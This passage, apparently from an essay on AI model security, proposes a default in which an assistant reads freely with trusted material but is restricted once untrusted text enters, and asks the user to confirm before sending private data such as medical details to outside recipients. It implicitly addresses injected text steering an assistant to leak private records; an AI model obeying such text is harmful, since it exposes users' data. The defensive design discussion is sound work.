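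A sensible default would therefore let the assistant read widely when it works only with trusted material, and restrict it once untrusted text enters the conversation. Some tasks, such as sending medical details to several insurers for a quote, would still need private records, outside text and an outside recipient together. For these, the assistant should show the user exactly what it would send and to whom, and wait for an answer.
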